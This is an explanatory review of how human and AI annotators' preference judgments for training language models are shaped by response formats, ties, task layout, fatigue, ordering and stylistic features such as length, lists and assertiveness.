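Using answers from 21 models hardly helped, because the models mostly shared the same leanings. The paper describes the gain from the new method as universal, but its full results contain one exception among 32 combinations of value, method and model. When the smaller model was only given examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt, the 21 models' answers worked better than the new method's.

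GPT-4o supplied every label in this experiment, so the result shows only that a model can learn a value in training when a judge applies it fairly consistently and the candidates differ on it. Human annotators are less consistent, and they care about many things besides these two dimensions. The researchers consider their positive result weaker than their negative one.

They then used the method with people to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

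### What stands out in a pair

Even when two responses differ on a value, annotators may ignore that value when choosing between them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on psychological research on how people form preferences on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. The pair of responses can determine which considerations seem relevant.

Bower and Balzano turn this idea into a formula. Their salient-feature model compares two items only on the features where they differ most, whereas the usual weighted sum counts every feature in every comparison. The same Bradley-Terry curve then converts the score difference into a choice probability. Bower and Balzano assume that people still have one underlying ranking, which would appear if they could weigh every feature of every item at once.

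In the simplest version, only the most conspicuous feature counts. Suppose an annotator gives equal weight to safety, the father's independence and keeping the matter within the family (again with invented values):

| Response | Safety | Independence | Within the family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the keys | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B: book an assessment | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| C: ask his brother | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

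A and B differ most in independence, so the annotator prefers B. B and C differ most in keeping things within the family, which favours C, and C and A differ most in safety, which favours A. These preferences form a cycle, so no three scores can reproduce them. If the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to equal numbers of these choices, it gives all three responses the same score, as if the annotator had no preference in any of the comparisons.

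*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, gives the same explanation for cycles in human preferences: different attributes dominate different comparisons. Bower and Balzano's evidence for cycles comes from simulations. Their best human data come from an earlier project that asked people which of two US legislative districts was more compact. In one set of three districts, A beat B every time and B beat C 67% of the time. Under the usual model, A should then have beaten C every time, but it won only 70% of the time. Of 48 such triplets, 17 broke this rule, but none formed a cycle. The salient-feature model predicted people's full rankings better than the ordinary weighted sum on six of seven test sets. On a second dataset, about shoes, it had no clear advantage.

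Under this model, the cancellation problem is worse for preference data. If two responses differ slightly in deference to tradition and greatly in length, the choice may reveal nothing about the annotator's view of tradition, even though the tradition term doesn't strictly cancel. Bower and Balzano also show that when a feature stands out in few pairs, estimating its weight takes many more comparisons.

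Length seems to compete with substance in people's ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) re-analysed 29,347 responses from PRISM, whose participants had first said which qualities they valued in an AI system. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as rough textual measures of the qualities it did ask about. These associations appeared even though Kirk and colleagues had told every model to keep to 50 words, partly to stop length from swaying people.

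### Who writes the prompts

Prompts about contested topics such as abortion give annotators more chance to disagree over values than prompts about topics such as pasta recipes. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

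The topics people discussed depended on what they were asked to do. Without guidance, they tended to discuss popular culture, recipes and travel. Those asked to talk about values had more conversations about relationships, job searches and religion, while those asked for controversy talked more about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Topics also varied with age and region. Older participants raised elections and travel more than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region.

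People also preferred different models when the topic changed. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who collected only everyday requests would therefore have reached a different conclusion about which models people prefer.

Developers can also write the prompts themselves, which lets many people judge the same prompt. For Community Alignment, the researchers had Llama generate 1,146 prompts, in addition to those that annotators wrote. They told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, human rights and several other subjects. Such exclusions are understandable, but they remove many of the questions on which values conflict most openly, probably including the one about the father with dementia.

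*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) suggests that limiting the range of topics also limits the range of preferences recorded. It sorted the reasons for choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, into 21 categories, and found that even fewer may account for most of the variation within any one topic. But the 50 people who checked these categories were explaining other users' choices between existing answers, so a value on which the answers never differed was unlikely to appear.

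Value-laden prompts reveal annotators' values only if the responses also differ in the values they express. If both responses to a question about abortion politely decline to take a side, annotators can only choose the better-written refusal. PRISM has unusually many controversial prompts, but the Meta researchers still could not effectively teach models traditional values from its original answers. Their survey found differences in values even with prompts as ordinary as a wedding toast.

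### The price of variety

More varied candidate responses may include some that people reject for reasons unrelated to values. In the Meta survey, the default answer was one of four options, yet the share of the time people chose it ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the United States. This may be partly because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so people with those values had two suitable answers and others had one. It may also have been the better answer. If the traditional option is preachy or clumsy, an annotator with traditional values may reject it, and the dataset then records a preference against traditional values.

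Answers written to represent a value can sound artificial. After seeing examples of the varied answers, one Llama model began its reply to a question about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". The Community Alignment researchers banned such openings. *PLURAL* (2026) is a dataset of contrasting response pairs made from people's survey answers. Its first-stage responses were also unrealistic because they were too terse for a real assistant, so a second stage expanded them.

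In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how different groups judge responses to gender-related prompts. They deliberately used a model without safety filtering to get a wide range of problematic responses. This is a sensible way to find out what people consider toxic, but it is less useful for learning how they would choose between two decent answers that reflect different ways of life.

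The best responses for studying a value would differ on that value and match in everything else. The Meta researchers came close to this in their survey by keeping every answer to two or three sentences and hand-picking sets of answers that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. That was feasible for 60 prompts but not for their dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons, so there they compromised by offering three varied answers and one default in the first turn of each conversation. Annotators who found all three varied answers worse could pick the default, but researchers could not tell from that choice whether they disliked the values or the writing.

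## Choosing, ranking and rating

The response format limits what an annotator can report. Someone comparing the two answers about the father who drives might find A slightly better, find both poor, or be undecided, but many screens offer only two buttons. Lambert calls the choice between rankings (putting outputs in order) and ratings (scoring each one) the largest decision in collecting preference data.

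### Six response formats

Suppose an annotator thinks A (take the keys) and B (book an assessment) are both decent, slightly prefers A, and likes C (ask his older brother) least. Choosing, ranking and rating each produce a different record of this opinion.

| Format | Possible record | What it leaves out | Training methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A chosen, B rejected | Strength of preference, indecision, whether either answer is any good | Bradley-Terry reward models, DPO |
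| Choice with "tie" or "both bad" | Tie | Which way the annotator leaned, and why they were undecided | The same, after dropping ties, or variants with a term for ties |
| Graded preference | A slightly better | Whether either answer is any good | The same, after binarisation, or variants that use the strength |
| Ranking of several | A, B, C | The size of the gaps | The same, after splitting the ranking into pairs |
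| Rating of one output | A: 5 out of 7 (and, separately, B: 5 out of 7) | Small differences between answers | Reward models that predict the rating, or pairs made from unequal ratings |
| Ratings per criterion | A: safety 6, kindness 3 | How the annotator weighs safety against kindness | Reward models that predict several ratings |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look for small differences. It did let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, but excluded those answers from the data. Ties still arose in 22% of the samples, where annotators disagreed and their average preference rounded to zero. It excluded these samples too.

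*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* suggests another reason why human preference datasets rarely allow indifference: it seems to carry no useful information about either response. Yet people often choose a tie when they can. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, found ties in 29.4% of a set of Chatbot Arena conversations.

The standard Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a number, ν, that is at least 1 and grows as people declare ties more readily:

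P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + ν × e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

P(tie) = 1 − P(A over B) − P(B over A)

If ν is 3 and the two scores are equal, A and B each win 25% of the time and tie the other 50%. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people find some pairs equal but the interface makes them choose, the fitted scores will misstate how strongly they prefer one response to another. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation, but that variants that gave ties their own probability could use the same pairs without that loss.

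Developers often collect the strength of a preference and then throw most of it away. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3 team had annotators use four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". It then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues would instead give each answer a number Z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and train on:

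loss = Z × log(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − Z) × log(1 + e^d)

If "A slightly better" has a target value Z of 0.75, the loss is smallest when d, A's score minus B's, is about 1.1, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins 75% of the time. A tie pulls the two scores together. In the experiments, reward models were more accurate when the preference labels had finer grades and when the data included a certain share of ties.

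Someone still has to define "slightly better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that it means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives every annotator the same scale, but it also changes the question to what other people would prefer. An annotator who firmly believes in taking the keys, but knows that most people would disagree, would have to mark B as better. In Coyne's terms, they would be supplying evidence about a community instead of their own view.

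Ranking several outputs at once is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt (Ouyang et al.). A ranking of n outputs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. But the pairs aren't independent judgments, since anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has automatically ranked A above C. A ranking therefore can't record circular preferences, where an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

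Ratings can show that both answers are bad, which most comparisons can't. The simplest ratings are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in chat products, and Lambert notes that Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can train on these single judgments directly. Developers can also turn ratings into pairs, as they did with UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, by matching the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. An experiment by Ali and colleagues on coarser scales showed that the number of steps on the scale also matters.

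Separate ratings for each criterion come closest to recording a conflict between values, because an annotator can mark one answer as safer and another as kinder. To combine these ratings into one score, though, the developer has to choose weights that the annotators never gave. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of how well language models handle executives' decisions, had evaluators rank answers, score them against a rubric and fill in a checklist. The checklist's more objective questions brought the most agreement between evaluators, but the checklists matched each evaluator's overall rankings less closely than the rubric scores did.

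### When ratings contradict choices

Changing how people are asked for a preference can reverse it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between bets and also put a price on each one. Many chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990), in *Preference Reversals*, give the example of an 8 in 9 chance of $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of $40. In one study, 71% of people chose the first bet, while 67% priced the second one higher. A common explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when setting a price. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in 1979, partly by using real money, but it persisted.

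Rating a chatbot's answer differs from pricing a bet, but both involve judging one thing at a time on a numerical scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether such ratings agree with choices between answers. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, answer 5,200 instructions five times each. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged these answers, and people judged a smaller sample. Both kinds of judge rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, picking one answer or "equal". Bansal and colleagues call these comparisons rankings.

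The researchers then converted the ratings into choices. If one answer had a 5 and the other a 4, that counted as choosing the first, and two equal ratings counted as "equal". For each pair:

consistency = 1 if the actual choice matches the converted ratings, and 0 otherwise

These are the results for 500 pairs that people judged, as percentages of all pairs:

| | Chose "equal" | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 |
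|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Only the pairs on the diagonal are consistent, and they make up 40.6% of the total, so 59.4% were inconsistent. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 58% of about 42,000 pairs were inconsistent.

Most of the roughly 60% disagreement between the two formats comes from pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. People rated one response higher and chose the other in only 14.2% of the human-annotated pairs. People also disagree a good deal within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1% agreement between formats. Changing the format therefore seems to have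 affected the answers about as much as changing the annotator, so the 60% figure alone doesn't show that the two formats bring out different preferences.

Their second experiment is better evidence of a systematic difference. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and choices. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

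| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each format favoured the reward model trained on that format. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the lower row is practically a tie. A developer would therefore have seen a clear winner after collecting only choices, but not after collecting only ratings.

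Both models in this study are long obsolete, and later work found less disagreement between ratings and choices. HelpSteer2-Preference found a correlation of 0.90 between annotators' preferences and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Its design made agreement easier, since annotators saw both responses while rating them and chose straight afterwards, and the team then averaged the most similar answers. Even so, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating on the five-point scale, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had likewise found that the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than the consistent ones. Ratings and choices differ mostly when two responses are close in quality, as is likely when each response favours a different reasonable value.

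### Whether choosing is easier and more reliable

The usual argument for pairwise choice is that comparing two things is easier than scoring one and doesn't require a shared scale. One annotator's 5 may be another's 6, and the same annotator may become stricter during the day.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement between the experts, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and 3,750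 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers.

The benefit was smaller in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), which gave professional translators three tasks. The table shows how much the translators agreed on which of two translations was better, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

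| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark the errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Say which of two translations is better | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better of two translations took about a third less time than marking errors one translation at a time, but hardly improved agreement. Most of the improvement in agreement came from seeing two translations together and still having to examine each one closely. Song and colleagues suspect that choosing is harder than it looks because translators must weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once.

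Comparison can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that a language-model judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. On average, the judge then switched its preference to the altered response in about 35% of cases when it compared pairs, but in only 9% when it scored responses separately. The researchers also wrote pairs of responses that followed formatting instructions equally well. Judges gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although a tie was an option.

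In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges similarly gave paired responses nearly the same scores on average, yet picked winners when they had to choose, and often picked a different one when asked again. These studies tested machines, so they don't establish how people behave, but they fit Bower and Balzano's idea that a comparison draws attention to whatever differs most. Ratings don't solve the problem of close calls either. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models and AI judges matched human judgments less well when responses were of similar quality, whether those judgments were ratings or choices.

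### Combining ratings and choices

A comparison shows which painting is better but not whether either is good. Zhao and colleagues therefore ranked the paintings using comparisons, then used the ratings on which experts agreed most as fixed points to place the ranking on the 1-to-5 scale. Two statistical methods gave nearly identical scores with these fixed points but diverged substantially without them.

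HelpSteer2-Preference combined the two for chatbot answers. Its annotators rated each response on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and then marked which response was slightly better, better or much better. The team counted these strengths as m = 1, 2 or 3 and tried two ways of adding them to the standard loss:

margin loss = log(1 + e^(−(d − m)))

scaled loss = m × log(1 + e^(−d))

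The margin loss pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled loss gives a strong preference more weight, as if the same pair had appeared two or three times. The team tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
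| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then choices with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The team concluded that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in it, and that ratings and choices complement each other. The differences are small for a test of about 3,000 items. RewardBench's makers also decided in advance which response is better, so its scores measure agreement with them and can't show which format more accurately records values on which people disagree.

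### People without a decisive answer

All these comparisons of formats assume that an annotator has a preference to report. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) ask what happens when someone holds several values and has no settled way of trading them off. They call these values priorities. Each priority has a weight and ranks decision rules, which specify what a system does in every case.

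When the person compares two outputs, each priority supports one of them to some degree. Flanigan and Si multiply this support by the priority's weight and add up the resulting evidence for each output separately. If the total evidence is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If there is enough evidence but it is nearly balanced between the two outputs, the person is conflicted. Otherwise, they have a decisive preference.

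Suppose an annotator gives equal weight to safety and the father's independence. Suppose also that the total must be at least 0.25 and the difference at least a quarter of the total.

| Comparison | Evidence for A | Evidence for the other | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflicted |
| A or a slightly vaguer version of A | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifferent |
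| A or a refusal to answer | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Prefers A |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so it predicts the same near-even choices for a painful dilemma and a trivial rewording. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are a special case of their own model, in which both thresholds are zero and every priority can be used on its own to judge each case.

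Some evidence suggests that people do get stuck. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of the 20. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Some priorities can't judge a case on its own at all. Imagine someone who wants an assistant to side with parents in 60% of family disputes and with their adult children in 40%. There are only two disputes, and the person's dissatisfaction is the sum of the squared distances from these targets:

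| Whom the assistant sides with | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| The parent both times | 0.32 |
| The parent once, the child once | 0.02 |
| The child both times | 0.72 |

Now an annotation screen shows this person only the first dispute. If the assistant sides with the child in the other dispute, choosing the parent here improves the outcome by 0.70. If it sides with the parent there, choosing the child here improves the outcome by 0.30. The person doesn't know which will happen, so they average the two and lean towards the parent. The same happens with the second dispute. The recorded preferences consistently favour parents, so a standard learning method produces an assistant that always sides with them, far from the near-even split the person wanted.

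With a target of exactly 50–50, the two considerations cancel out and the priority doesn't show in the person's answers. Flanigan and Si prove that a person who holds such a priority and a person who doesn't can give indistinguishable answers, so no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal its weight. In one of their examples, someone cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about family. The learner detects only the concern for family and adopts a rule that gives the family everything, which is almost the worst possible result by the person's own standards.

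The proof assumes that people don't distinguish between the ways the system might behave elsewhere, but real annotators may. Someone who believes that chatbots always side with the young might choose the parent's side to correct this. That choice would contain some information, but it would depend on a belief about chatbots that the dataset doesn't record.

Flanigan and Si also simulated undecided people who had to choose. These simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured whoever resembled them most. The learned rules lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases.

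Letting people report indecision usually made learning much faster. At moderate thresholds, the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices and 0.34 when the learner dropped the undecided answers. Forced choice did worse even though the forced choosers in this test behaved exactly as the learner assumed. An "undecided" answer is informative because people give it when the evidence on the two sides is either weak or nearly equal. Separating conflict from indifference made learning barely any faster. When people were undecided about nearly everything, forced choice did better.

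These results depend on people reporting indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real annotators might overuse an "undecided" option to save effort, which is the fence-sitting the HelpSteer team wanted to prevent. Their learner also chose its own questions, and the benefit may shrink when a learner can't.

They propose keeping pairwise comparison but first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using the comparisons to estimate how much each priority weighs. A learner given the 60–40 target, for instance, could correctly interpret the leaning towards parents. For the person who wants an exact 50–50 split, it would need a different kind of question, about the assistant's behaviour across many conversations.

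## Screen layout, order and effort

Annotators can answer the same question about the same text differently depending on where it appears on the screen, what they answered just before it and how many items they have already judged. Rewording the question can also shift people's choices, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found.

Survey researchers have documented such effects for decades. They explain them partly by satisficing, which means picking an answer that is good enough instead of weighing every option. Some people even give false answers to shorten the survey. Order and wording also affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts, which is a problem for preference data because it records opinions.

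### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read a tutorial with definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout. The table shows how often annotators applied each label.

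| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, with both labels and "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

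The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They don't establish why it produced fewer labels, but satisficing is a plausible reason, since annotators can tick one box and move on, whereas separate screens require a decision about each label.

People also tended to apply a label less often when they were asked about it second. Among those who went through all their tweets twice, offensive-language labels fell from 59.0% to 54.4%, and hate-speech labels from 33.5% to 31.8%, when they came in the second round. When the two questions alternated, hate-speech labels fell by 1.4 points when that question came second, while offensive-language labels hardly changed.

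Kern and colleagues also summarise a 2022 experiment in which Beck and colleagues found a larger order effect. People labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second. Offensive-language labels stayed at about 34% to 35% in either order. With both labels on one screen, the figure for offensive language was 40.0%, so splitting the task lowered it in 2022 but raised it in the later experiment. A developer therefore can't correct for layout by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

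Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on each layout's labels using BERT, a small language model, and tested them on 750 other tweets with labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The single-screen layout produced the worst classifier for offensive language. Classifiers trained on the layout that asked about hate speech in the second round needed more data to reach acceptable performance on hate speech.

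However, classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. They probably would have if each had learned a distinct idea of hate speech from its layout. The layouts may mostly have changed how readily and how carefully people applied a label. The experiment also did not compare two separate groups using the same layout, so it can't show how much of the disagreement about individual tweets came from the layout and how much from having different people.

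### Tired annotators

Fatigue might explain some of the order effects. Kern and colleagues found that offensive-language labels from the second round were harder for classifiers to predict than those from the first, and they suggest that annotators were tired by then.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of "autopilot" in three people who labelled texts for sentiment over several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the three annotators. Agreement between them fell most steeply in the same late batches. Batches with more one-sided texts would also produce longer runs, so this is fairly weak evidence of inattention.

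*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for changes in a rater's state while they annotate chatbot answers. It is still a hypothesis that these changes carry over into reward models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends setting realistic time expectations, reviewing unusually fast answers and using pay schemes that don't penalise careful work. These precautions take little effort, and developers can adopt them without knowing the exact size of the effect.

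### From tweets to chatbot answers

The layout experiments are about classifying tweets, so they apply to preference data only by analogy. If a layout makes people less willing to tick "hate speech", every tweet will tend to get fewer of those labels. In a choice between two responses, a similar general reluctance would affect both responses and might cancel out.

The analogy is closer when annotators rate several criteria before giving an overall judgment, as they did for HelpSteer2-Preference. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group check chatbot outputs for a list of errors and then score their overall quality, while another group gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error on the list, so the checklist changed what the overall score measured.

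This fits the idea that people partly construct their preferences during the task. In the example of the father who drives, a question about safety just before the final choice might favour response A (take the keys), while a question about respect in the same place might favour B (book an assessment together). The final question and the kind of record produced would be the same in both cases.

### AI annotators and task design

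To see how task design affects AI annotators, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. They kept the definitions and basic instructions constant and varied three things:

- **Structure:** both labels in one reply with offensive language first, both in one reply with hate speech first, or a separate request for each label.
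- **Presentation:** one tweet at a time or six together.
- **Confidence:** labels alone or labels with a confidence score.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs, and each model labelled every tweet three times in each.

When a model labeled the same items again under the same design, the median agreement between runs, corrected for chance, was 0.91. The median fell to 0.76 when the researchers changed to another reasonable design. They used the majority label from three runs for this second comparison, so random variation between runs can hardly explain the drop. A developer who checks an AI annotator by running it again will therefore overestimate how stable its labels are.

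The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. The choice of model caused the largest differences on average. Showing six tweets together lowered the share labelled as offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, while the share labelled as hate speech rose in three models and fell in four. Asking for confidence scores raised the share labelled as offensive by 2.3 points.

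Reiter and colleagues compared these results with the human labels from the 2023 experiment. The human annotators were not asked for confidence scores, so the fairest comparison uses only the six AI designs without confidence scores. The table shows the standard deviation of the labelled share across designs, in percentage points.

| Annotators | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People, five layouts | 3.3 | 2.7 |
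| Language models, six designs | 4.6 | 5.1 |

By this measure, the models were 1.4 times as sensitive to design as people for offensive language and 1.9 times as sensitive for hate speech. The ratios are rough because the human and AI designs weren't the same. Each human layout also had different annotators, which probably raises the human figures somewhat.

Putting both labels together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' by 2.7 when offensive language came first. Piloting a task on people therefore doesn't show how an AI annotator will respond to it. Reiter and colleagues didn't train anything on the AI labels, so their study doesn't show how much of this sensitivity would carry over to a model trained on them.

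When AI judges compare two chatbot answers, the clearest problem is that the order of the answers can change the verdict. In *LLMAdBench*, a study of advertising in chatbots, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight leading models judge pairs of answers in both orders. On average, the models' verdicts changed 31% of the time when the order was swapped, and the most consistent model's changed 24% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that the judges favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language tested.

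Order seems to matter much less for people. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The first answer won 49.94% of the time. Some users could still habitually favour one side if others favour the other, but users overall seem to have little preference for either.

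### When checking costs more than guessing

Suppose response A also states firmly that the father's doctor is legally required to report him. Whether that is true depends on where the father lives, and checking takes several minutes. An annotator who doesn't check has to judge the claim by how it sounds.

Hosking and colleagues told annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 per pair of outputs. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour. At that rate, an annotator had less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in both outputs. Spending four extra minutes on one claim would have cut their pay for that pair to about £5 an hour.

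The researchers tested whether annotators trust a confident tone by giving chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
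|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. The cautious outputs contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The percentages seem to rest on only about 60 outputs per style, and the researchers acknowledge that their own judgments weren't strictly unbiased. Checking a claim still takes longer than believing it, although the error rates are out of date because the chatbots are from 2023.

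Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68). Better answers may sound more confident, so this correlation alone doesn't show that annotators were fooled.

The same ambiguity affects newer research on style. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how several features of an answer were associated with winning in the French votes, controlling for the model that wrote it and the other features. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature between two otherwise evenly matched answers.

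| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are modest for a single vote, but adjusting for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds after a longer conversation. People who continue may read more carefully, but they may also differ in what they ask and why. The site's operators say in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting.

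Zilinskas and colleagues leave open whether style is a bias. Good models may use clear structure because it helps readers, in which case removing its effect would remove information about quality. The adjusted rankings didn't match independent tests of ability any better than the raw ones. Determining whether style biases raters or reflects quality would take an experiment that changes the style and keeps the content the same.

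*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came close to such an experiment. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). But people and reward models largely agreed in preferring lists.

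A reward model can turn a moderate human preference into a near-universal one. In a sample of the data behind the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. If a reward model learns to add 0.64 for a list, it will score the answer with the list higher in *every* otherwise equal pair. In the rewriting experiment, the reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to use lists in general, including in the roughly one-third of cases where people chose the answer without one.

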